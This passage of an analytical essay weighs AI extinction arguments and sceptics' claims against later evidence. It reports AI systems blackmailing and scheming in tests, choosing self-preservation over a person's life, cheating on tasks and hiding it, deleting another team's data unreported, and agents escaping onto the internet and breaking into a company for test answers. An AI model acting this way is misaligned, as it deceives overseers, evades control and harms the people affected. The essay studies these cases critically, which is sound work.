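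The cookie example leaves out training. Developers have rewarded chatbots for sounding friendly, so a chatbot would probably sound friendly whatever its motives, whereas nobody has rewarded the coworker thousands of times for looking generous. It is therefore reasonable to discount friendliness as evidence of good motives, but the same discount has to apply to bad behaviour. Flattery is also weak evidence of a hidden drive if training rewarded the model for pleasing users, and so is cheating if training rewarded it for passing tests.

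### Human drives or alien ones

The same appendix contains the plainest claim of confirmation. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed.
- Several models chose to let a person die to save themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
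- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They write that these cases "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts" and contrast sharply with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice.

Barnett and his colleagues reply that all six behaviours are distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was himself human. They also consider such behaviour rare, since most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic.

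S.K., a commenter who reprinted the essay with objections inserted between its paragraphs, gave examples of stranger behaviour. One version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it online, and Claude models have shown a similar fascination. Grok played a robot Hitler when its operators had only told it not to shy away from well-supported politically incorrect claims. S.K. argued that almost no ordinary person would respond to that instruction this way.

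The spirals are the best evidence for alien drives in this exchange, because few people would have listed them in advance as something humans do. The rest of the evidence mainly shows that neither side had said beforehand which behaviours would count as human and which as alien. People have done almost every kind of bad thing, so a "human drives" theory can explain nearly any misbehaviour by a system that learned from human writing, and an "alien drives" theory can explain the same misbehaviour by pointing to the odd way it came about.

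The book's own wording further weakens the claim of confirmation. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict". If so, no particular list of misbehaviour can look just like what their theory predicts. The theory does predict that something unwanted will turn up, and the six cases count against the view that it is easy to make AIs nice. But they don't confirm the theory, because another theory, that AIs pick up human vices along with human virtues, explains them equally well.

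S.K. also said that if the AIs' drives were human, keeping them safe could be no easier than keeping the Germans from embracing Nazism. That is a fair point about danger, but making it means giving up the claim about alien drives.

### Can a claim about superintelligence be tested early?

A claim can be meaningful even if it is hard to test. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under a hundred tonnes is making a definite claim, even if only bicycles have crossed it so far. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, calls the questions unsettled in its title, but unsettled questions can still be meaningful.

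Barnett and his colleagues thought the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone. They wrote that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. S.K. answered that no existing AI could survive without people or take over from them, so a plot would gain it nothing. The old texts support this answer. In Yudkowsky's 2016 fable, the AI behaves well while it is weak, so the absence of plots in 2025 is consistent with his view but is not evidence for it.

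But the engineer has tested samples of the steel. Barnett and his colleagues are asking for equivalent evidence about AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares mostly offer the analogy with evolution that Soares had used in 2017. The essay objects that evolution could adjust only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns in a lifetime. It argues that the results of training should be easier to predict, because training adjusts every number in a neural network directly. Barnett and his colleagues compare training to upbringing. A person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will come to condemn it too, so "you do get what you train for". S.K. replied that strict upbringing has never put an end to extramarital sex. That example is about what people do rather than what they condemn. People can sincerely condemn something and keep doing it, and an AI might too.

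Others replied that Barnett's side had made no better predictions. Barnett had complained in another post that MIRI's researchers rarely offer novel predictions about what will happen before the disaster. One defender of MIRI found this maddening. He said MIRI had predicted that general AI was coming and would kill everyone, and everyone else had denied both. In his account, when the evidence began to favour MIRI on the first point, everyone else conceded it, still denied the second, and called MIRI's claim on the second unfalsifiable.

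He also rejected the usual meaning of "unfalsifiable." In his view, calling a single theory unfalsifiable makes sense only as shorthand for saying that it and some rival predict the same things, so evidence can't separate them and both have the problem.

Another participant objected that a claim can be falsifiable even if its opposite isn't. Jesus's arrival tomorrow would refute "Jesus will not come again," but no day without him can refute "Jesus will come again." The defender answered that each such day is still slight evidence against his return, and that this evidence adds up. He added that modern cosmology would also fail the strict standard, since its main theories allow a tiny chance of almost any observation.

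The arithmetic supports him for theories that specify when to expect something. If one theory gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance every year and a rival gives it none, five years without a catastrophe have a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, on the first theory and 100 per cent on the second. Someone who started out 50 per cent confident in the first theory should end at 0.59 / 1.59, or 37 per cent. But Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". Years without a catastrophe before anyone builds it don't count against that claim.

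Both participants were right about something. A reader deciding what to believe needs to compare the two sides, and it is unfair to demand early tests from only one. But someone whose theory no early event could count against has taken less risk than someone who names such an event, and deserves less credit when things go badly. Lakatos would similarly ask whether each new version of the theory predicted anything unexpected.

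One participant tested the complaint on MIRI's first blog post, "The Power of Intelligence" (2007), which he chose to avoid cherry-picking. He took from it the claims that an AI can make money, be charismatic, cure ageing and prove the Riemann hypothesis. He thought they had held up very well, but also that nothing could have refuted them, since an AI with no charisma in 2025 would not show that AIs can't have any. MIRI deserves some credit for these claims, because few people took them seriously in 2007. But they address only whether machine intelligence can be powerful, and Mechanize's founders also believe it can.

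People worried about AI can write testable forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo deliberately filled *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027, with predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. In February they estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace, and by July 2026 a preliminary analysis had raised that to about 75 per cent. They disclosed that the February result depended on the method: averaging by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, averaging individual predictions gave 75, and the median was 84. They used the lower range because they thought it the better indicator. At 65 per cent of the pace, the rise to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. These comparisons test the predicted path to superintelligence, but not whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.

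### The book after one year

The book's claim was about machines that did not exist in 2025. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), published the same day as the book, says that people will by default lose control of superhuman AI. The summary is useful because its author could not have adjusted it to fit later events.

On 16 September 2026, exactly a year later, Yudkowsky and colleagues published a retrospective called *One Year Closer*, a title that presents the year as a step towards the outcome they had warned of. They wrote that Anthropic had "stumbled upon" the hacking ability of a nation state in its Mythos model by March. They also wrote that OpenAI's agents broke loose in May and were active online in large numbers by June, and that Anthropic's agents manipulated people in a similar incident. According to the retrospective, OpenAI was only partly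 candid at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien adopted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a series of secret "civilizations". In their telling, swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, investigated their own mortality, debated, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) says that even "rogue" treats software as human, which makes good headlines but hinders understanding. Word choice affects how closely an event seems to match a prediction. The same event can be described as "a civilization escaped", which sounds like the book's story about an AI takeover, or as "programs got out of a badly sealed test", which sounds like an ordinary security failure. A judge should write down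 what the agents did in the plainest available terms before comparing it with any old text.

Nobody had built a superintelligence by the anniversary, so events that year could not confirm or refute the book's main claim. They could only provide evidence about its premises, such as the claim that training gives AIs aims nobody intended.

### Cheating on tasks

Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI finds a way to score well without doing the job. This includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one test, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

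The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs. Among Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Faisal reports that the highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

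The early texts come fairly close to describing this. The agent that deleted the file made much the same mistake as Soares's broom because both got credit for a result that left out something people cared about. But if agents had behaved honestly, Yudkowsky would not have had to count that as a failed prediction, because he had expected badly designed systems to behave well at first.

He was not alone in expecting it. Barnett and his colleagues, who think his theory is worthless, name reward hacking and flattery among the most plausible future risks because current systems already show them. People who predict extinction and people who predict a series of fixable faults both expected cheating, so it is little evidence for one view over the other.

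Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, sometimes with instructions not to cheat, and auditing 1,518 runs individually. Without those instructions, 37 per cent of the apparent successes involved cheating. The strictest instructions, which threatened automatic failure, cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Much of the cheating therefore occurred when nobody had told the models not to cheat. The remaining cheating is harder to blame on unclear instructions, and it fits the claim that an AI can understand a rule without caring about it. Four models cheated more after a warning, which no theory in this dispute had predicted.

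Britain's AI Security Institute found something closer to Yudkowsky's 2016 fable, in which the AI hides its plan from the programmers. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Concealment is more worrying than cheating, but people who cheat often deny it too.

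The spread in Gray Swan's results somewhat favours Barnett's side. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a mature AI's preferences would almost certainly not match ours, "no matter how it was trained". Yet the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, which suggests that developers' choices make an enormous difference to behaviour at this level. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a well-behaved model may only have learned what testers check, and S.K. thinks the leading models probably know when someone is testing them. That may be right, but a defender who discounts the best model's 0.8 per cent as a product of training can't then treat the worst model's 62.8 per cent as evidence of the AI's true drives.

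### The agents that got out

The incidents of summer 2026 are the most dramatic evidence anyone has offered for the old warnings. Stokel-Walker reported in August, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that agents running on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents across companies, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm.

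That count should be compared with the total number of sessions. With invented figures, 30,000 incidents in 500 million sessions would be 6 in every 100,000. A low rate would support the view that such behaviour is rare, but it would not reassure someone who thinks a single failure by a powerful enough AI would be fatal. Linford (2026), in *An AI extinction alarm meets 481 million transcripts*, reports that Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found no sign of agents coordinating. The scan can't show what happened at OpenAI, but it is evidence against the expectation that agents would coordinate wherever they are at work.

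Of the early texts, Omohundro's paper on AI drives fits recent events best. He named the behaviour, including the gathering of resources, and explained that it arises because resources help with almost any goal. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the agents that broke into another company in July were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This closely matches his account, because the break-in was a means to a good score and did not require anyone to give the agents a desire for power.

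Omohundro's theory fits conflicting results more easily when they concern self-protection. Some agents investigated their own mortality, which seems to confirm the theory, while others sacrificed themselves, which seems to contradict it. His defenders can explain the sacrifices because he treats self-protection as only a means to a goal, and an agent can stop without harming its goal if its copies will keep pursuing it. That explanation is sound, but a theory that fits both results gets no support from either unless someone had worked out beforehand when to expect each one.

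Barnett's principle that you get what you train for also explains the break-in. Developers rewarded agents for succeeding at hacking tests, and the agents hacked. On this view, the developers rewarded the wrong behavior and can correct that. The incidents therefore support Omohundro over people who thought AI would stay passive until somebody gave it a lust for power, but they hardly help decide between him and Barnett.

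They do bear on a narrower disagreement about whether people get more than one try. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI's history into two periods and say engineers must solve the problem in the first, while the AI "is small and weak, and can't escape onto the internet". Barnett and his colleagues denied that there would be a sharp line between the two. They expected AIs that could resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and compared future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but can't take over the world.

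The agents of 2026 look like that middle case. They escaped onto the internet, and people survived and studied what had gone wrong. A defender of the book can say that the sentence is about an AI that can escape and also improve itself and invent biological weapons, since it goes on to mention self-improvement and new biotechnology. That is a reasonable reading, but it means accepting that there is a stage in between.

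Barnett's side had also expected people to notice and fix problems at that stage, as OpenAI had done with successive language models. This went poorly in the summer, when the agents were loose for weeks before OpenAI told the public even part of the story. The December results look better, because the company whose agents had escaped now had the model that cheated least. OpenAI had fixed either something general or only what tests like Gray Swan's can detect. If the fix was general, unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents outside the tests should become rarer in 2027, even as the agents grow more capable. If it was narrow, those actions should continue while the test scores stay low.

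## The same charge against critics of AI risk

Critics of AI risk can also be judged on their past claims. Some assumed that builders would keep a dangerous AI isolated, but companies connected their AI systems to the internet. Others wrote that the danger was centuries away, or that software has no purposes of its own. A judge can treat these claims the same way as Yudkowsky's, by finding the original wording, working out what it ruled out, and checking whether the author announced any change.

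### The AI effect

The usual charge against sceptics is that they stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it. This is called the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck described it in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with a well-known one-line version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

Chess is the standard example. In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't. When Deep Blue won a whole match in 1997, other critics attributed the win to brute force. Hofstadter dropped his test only after a machine had started to pass it, which fits the charge of goalpost-moving.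 But he said he had been wrong, so this was a revision of his view rather than goalpost-moving.

Whether a machine is intelligent and whether it is dangerous are separate questions, just as Deep Blue beat Kasparov regardless of whether it counts as intelligent. The AI effect matters for risk mainly when a critic reassures people by saying that AI can't even do some particular task.

### Ng and overpopulation on Mars

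Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known early objection in an interview still available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Siegel (2015) reposted it under the same title on 27 February 2015. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work on the problem productively now.

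Ng made a broader version of this claim in 2016, when he told other people what not to worry about instead of explaining how he spent his own time, as he had in 2015. Fortune (2016) quoted him as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." His answer on Quora, reprinted as *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, has "evil superintelligence" in place of killer robots. He added that he didn't object to committees studying the question, as long as he wasn't on them.

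The date he gave is too vague to be proved wrong, since he said "maybe" and "I don't know". His reason for expecting a long wait is easier to check. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms", because translation programs had processed far more text than any person could read and still translated worse than people. Language models now translate fluently, so that evidence no longer holds. But he didn't say how different the algorithms would have to be, and today's models are still neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data.

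His claim that nobody could work productively on the problem has held up worst. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them worried about this danger, published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers later used it to make chatbots follow instructions. This shows that there was useful work to do, though not that the danger was near.

Ng's remark that he saw no path for software "to turn evil" is hard to score, because the people he was answering mostly feared something else. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a 2020 blog post, objected that the concern is an AI that is competent, whether or not it is evil.

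Andrew Ng has not changed his position. Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026) reports that in September he called the warnings science fiction and a PR wave meant to shape regulation, and that he had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023. Ten days later, CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) said that AI going rogue had "left the realm of science fiction" over the summer. Both claims could be right, since Ng was talking about extinction and CBS about AI getting out of control.

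Collier complained that MIRI had kept its conclusion while the technology changed completely. Keeping a conclusion is not moving the goalposts, but anyone who finds it suspicious has the same reason to ask whether Ng still thinks the danger is hundreds of years off. Ng is suspicious of the motives behind the warnings, but that doesn't tell us whether his estimate has changed.

### Etzioni's survey and his canaries

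Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, gave a different reason in December 2014. According to the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought expecting AI to act for its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He added that programs could not yet pass science tests for fourth-graders.

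In September 2016 Etzioni turned to timing. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes a one-question survey of 193 fellows of the main American AI society, which asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence" as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni took this to mean that 92.5 per cent of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

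His article has circulated under two titles, one to the effect that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity, and a milder one that most think it less of a threat than readers might suppose. Neither claim follows from a survey question about when superintelligence will arrive. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made this objection in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. Russell was worried about the risk although he had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey.

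The survey has done well as a forecast so far. The first ten years ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence that met Bostrom's definition, and "more than 25 years" will be wrong only if someone builds one before 2041. Etzioni's own horizon was longer. He told Inverse in 2016 that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of "50-year-plus, 100-year-plus".

His examples of what AI couldn't do held up less well. By 2016 he was citing an eighth-grade science test as one, and in 2019 a program from his own institute scored over 90 per cent on such a test. In February 2020 he published a new list of warning signs he called canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air. *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises them: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas.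 A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to resolve, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where "it" means the trophy.

Etzioni's list no longer included school science tests, and an unfriendly reader could call that the AI effect. But he named the new signs in advance, and said that once one appeared, there would be ample time to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

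Etzioni's Winograd canary has collapsed. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* pointed out at the time that OpenAI's GPT-2 had already raised the best score from 63 to 71 per cent, compared with about 92 for people, and later models closed the gap. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities but can't go everywhere, so whether that canary has collapsed depends on how strictly "fully" is read. AI rarely practises medicine without a doctor. It does a growing share of AI research, though people still direct it, and it's unclear from Etzioni's wording whether that counts as formulating its own learning problems.

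The 2020 post criticized his remaining claim, about ample time, most strongly. Its author compared waiting for canaries to funding disease control only after an outbreak has started.

Early in 2026, Etzioni said in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom* that AI agents are "still tools". In *Etzioni on AI* that October, Etzioni (2026) described a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark. They disagreed over whether the summer's breakout at OpenAI was rogue AI or human error, but agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. That fits his 2020 plan, which called for safeguards once the canaries started dying.

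Etzioni most needs to revisit his calculator comparison. His claim is still literally true, because the agents that broke into another company did it to get test answers, not for any purpose of their own. But calculators don't break into companies to get answers, as these agents did. Omohundro had argued in 2007 that a system could do such things in pursuit of a goal somebody gave it, and Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy doesn't address that argument.

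### El Louadi's three missing phenomena

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, by Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis, made the charge in its most checkable form. El Louadi argued on 30 November 2025 that the case for extinction requires "sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or intractable lethal misalignment", and that nobody had observed any of them. He was answering *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He described the book as asserting that superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade, which turns its conditional claim into a dated forecast.

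He defined self-improvement best. He wrote that no system had shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement", that experiments gave modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that people had produced every major new design. He is still right about "autonomous", because people still direct AI research. "Sustained" is less precise, because he didn't say how many cycles would be enough.

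He also offered a measurement of diminishing returns. Research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score above 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink near the top. With invented starting points, a model that goes from 50 to 66.1 per cent removes 32 per cent of its errors, and one that goes from 88 to 91.6 per cent removes 30 per cent. The shrinking gains are therefore very weak evidence of diminishing returns.

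El Louadi's paper gives no test for "strategic awareness", and the term doesn't appear in his table of risks. Someone worried about AI will call the behaviour of the agents that escaped in 2026 strategic. El Louadi could reply that it was pattern completion, which is also how he explains why models make things up, and the paper gives no way to tell who is right.

The last item is worse because people can observe that a fault hasn't been fixed yet, but not that it is intractable. If "lethal" means lethal to humanity, nobody would be left to observe it. El Louadi wrote that catastrophic failure rates had fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", which would be good evidence against the item, but he cited no measurements.

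One of El Louadi's three items was clear enough to check, and he hasn't been proved wrong on it. He concluded that the absence of all three should make people more sceptical of a catastrophe soon. That is sound in principle, but how much more sceptical they should be depends on how likely his opponents thought these things were by November 2025. *AI 2027*, as Lifland and Kokotajlo describe it, put the takeoff in 2027, so the absence of a takeoff in 2025 is no evidence against it. El Louadi conceded that data up to 2025 "doesn't rule out future acceleration", and a critic who now quotes his paper should quote that too.

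### Forecasts against 18 months of progress

Ng's and Etzioni's reassurances rested partly on AI progress being slow. The best recent check on this is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. Some of the forecasts came from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which regularly collects predictions from experts, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the public.

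| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI solves an unsolved maths problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90bn | $100bn by July |
| Task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April |
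| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard maths), end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38bn | About $65bn |

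Todd judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. The expert panel had given a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7 per cent by the end of 2027.

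Todd chose the questions, many of which he had forecast himself, and 18 months is a short period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found a smaller error for 2025 alone. The median forecast in its survey was 40 per cent on FrontierMath, where the actual score was 40.7, but it was 20 points too low on a hacking test. Sceptics also got some things right. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus forecast that no single system would manage more than four of a list of agreed tasks by the end of 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as correct. But Marcus also called a forecast of the breakthroughs in maths "pure fantasy".

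These results count against anyone who said there was no need to worry because AI was moving slowly, but they don't show that AI will be dangerous. A system can get better at maths very quickly and remain harmless, and Etzioni's argument about autonomy would be no stronger or weaker if progress had taken fifty years.

Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, denies that AI will cause human extinction by 2030 but grants that it poses many real risks. Because his claim includes a date, it is much easier to check than Ng's.

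### When a new test is fair

Critics accused of the AI effect can answer that they have learned something. People once thought chess required general intelligence, but a program without general intelligence won, so chess was a poor test. This answer is often right. Deep Blue could only play chess. In 1988, well before its victory, the roboticist Hans Moravec had also written that it is comparatively easy to make computers play games at an adult level and very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. A critic who rejected chess on those grounds had a reason that predated the win and correctly implied what else the machine would fail at.

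The defence is weaker when critics raise the objection only after a machine has passed the test, and predict nothing from it. In September 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away". A reader answered that models had gone from 2 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 to solving it within the year. This was premature, since the first verified perfect score came in November. Another reader replied that benchmarks are "knowledge checks rather than reads on raw intelligence". That might be true of some benchmarks, but the reader didn't say what a machine would have to do to show raw intelligence, so no future result could count against the claim.

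Newport's own claim has a similar gap, because he didn't name the missing innovations. If he listed three now, a reader in 2028 could check whether anyone had made them and whether superintelligence was any closer.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to write such a list. They ask experts to name milestones and map how each leads to the next, so that every warning sign comes with an argument for why it matters. If a machine then reaches a milestone and nothing else on the map follows, the experts can see which link was wrong and say so. A critic who has made such a map can drop a test that proved misleading without being evasive, while one who hasn't should at least admit to having believed in the old test, as Hofstadter did.

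## Deciding whether a question was closed

People who argue about old predictions often end by declaring a question closed, which makes sense only if both sides agree on what the question was. When an old text can be read in several ways, each reading raises a different question, and an event can close one without closing the others.

### Three verdicts on the values dispute

The argument over Barnett's claim about GPT-4 has produced at least three verdicts. Each treats a different question as the real one:

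| Verdict | The real question, on this view | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It was answered | Can a machine judge everyday outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, without anyone writing out human values by hand? | Largely yes |
| Nobody ever asked it | Will a superintelligence understand what people want? | Yes, and MIRI always thought so |
| A harder question replaced it | Can anyone make a very powerful AI pursue what people value, however hard it searches for loopholes? | Nobody knows |

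Two people could accept all three of these answers and still disagree about whether the question was closed, because they disagree about which question the old argument for danger depended on.

### A procedure for judging closure

The first step is to write the question in words that both sides would have accepted at the time. "Is alignment hard?" is too vague, and "Has GPT-4 solved value identification?" would have meant nothing in 2016. Both sides could probably have accepted "Before anyone builds a superintelligence, will a machine judge everyday outcomes about as sensibly as an ordinary adult?" It uses no later terms and leaves open whether the answer matters.

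The next step is to list who held which answer at the time, with a dated quotation for each person. Some entries will be blank. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early, which suggests that both would have answered no. The list should mark this as an inference from a later admission. An author whose entry is blank gets no credit for predicting the right answer.

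The next step is to find how likely each person thought the event was. Two people may both answer "probably not" when one gives the event a 40 per cent chance and the other 5 per cent. If it happens, the person who said 5 per cent has much more to explain. Where people gave no number, their spending and advice may help show what they believed, but a probability that a judge reconstructs years later is a guess.

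Finally, keep separate records of three things:

- What evidence settled. Language models showed that machines can judge everyday outcomes sensibly.
- What people stopped discussing. The argument over whether a gatekeeper could contain a boxed AI lost most of its practical interest when companies connected their systems to the internet. Nobody had run the test.
- What people redefined. "Specifying" human values once meant writing down a function. It can now also mean asking a trained model, which is much easier.

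Only the evidence can close a question. Silence on a question is a poor sign of agreement, because people can argue about AI risk for a long time without changing their minds, and they may stop because they are tired of arguing. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much.

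### The Olympiad forecasts

In 2021, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to identify in advance which events would test one of their disagreements. Christiano expected AI to transform the world more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, but they had trouble finding earlier events on which their forecasts differed. Yudkowsky named some that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion to train one model, but Christiano didn't expect that before the danger had passed either. Christiano was willing to bet on very fast economic growth, but his terms would have paid Yudkowsky only when the end of the world looked close.

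Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day contest in which the world's best school mathematicians attempt six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as at least 16 per cent. Christiano gave only a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He had first thought 2025 was out of reach, but raised his estimates within a week after looking at old problems and medal thresholds.

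He also worked out beforehand how much credit each result would give. Yudkowsky's probability of a gold was twice Christiano's, so a gold would give Yudkowsky log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit of credit. No gold would give Christiano log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits. An observer who initially trusted both equally and took their numbers at face value would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano about 10 per cent more than Yudkowsky without one. Christiano at first suggested updating this way, then withdrew the suggestion because neither of them had thought about the contest very carefully.

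In 2025, before that year's contest, he set out detailed terms on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would concede after a credible public announcement that an AI had met these conditions:

- Its developers had built it before 15 July 2025 and did not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- It solved enough problems completely to earn gold, with no partial credit.
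- It took no more than four and a half hours over each day's problems.
- It submitted one proof per problem, though it could write many drafts and choose between them.

He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Olympiad officials certified Google's result, but OpenAI, which had not entered the competition, graded its own model, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Christiano confirmed the result, and the market resolved to yes on 9 December.

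Some of the wording was still ambiguous. Yudkowsky had written of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's terms required a system that existed before the contest. Christiano said he would have raised his estimate to 10 per cent if companies could try the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about whether gold on the 2024 paper would count, until Christiano said he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

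He also wrote that letting an AI attempt any past Olympiad at any time was obviously not what the two had in mind. But in his 2021 comment, Yudkowsky had given past problems that the AI hadn't trained on as an example of what could show the capability. Christiano left that part out when he quoted the comment in his 2022 post, and Yudkowsky never corrected the omission. Both men could have claimed to have won if an AI had done brilliantly on old papers and badly on the new one, but the AIs did well on the new one.

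### What the gold medals settled

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a blog post from July 2025, called the bet "not super clear cut" because Christiano had largely been doubting that AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither company's model did. This seems too generous to him, since the post itself quotes his forecasts about gold and about the hardest problem separately. He was wrong about gold, but right about the hardest problem, which was Problem 6 under the rule he had fixed for choosing it.

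The medals settled whether AI could reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, but they were only modest evidence on larger questions. Christiano had written that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. Each change roughly doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3 and from 3:7 to 1:1. But he had called the contest mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it would be weak evidence on whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

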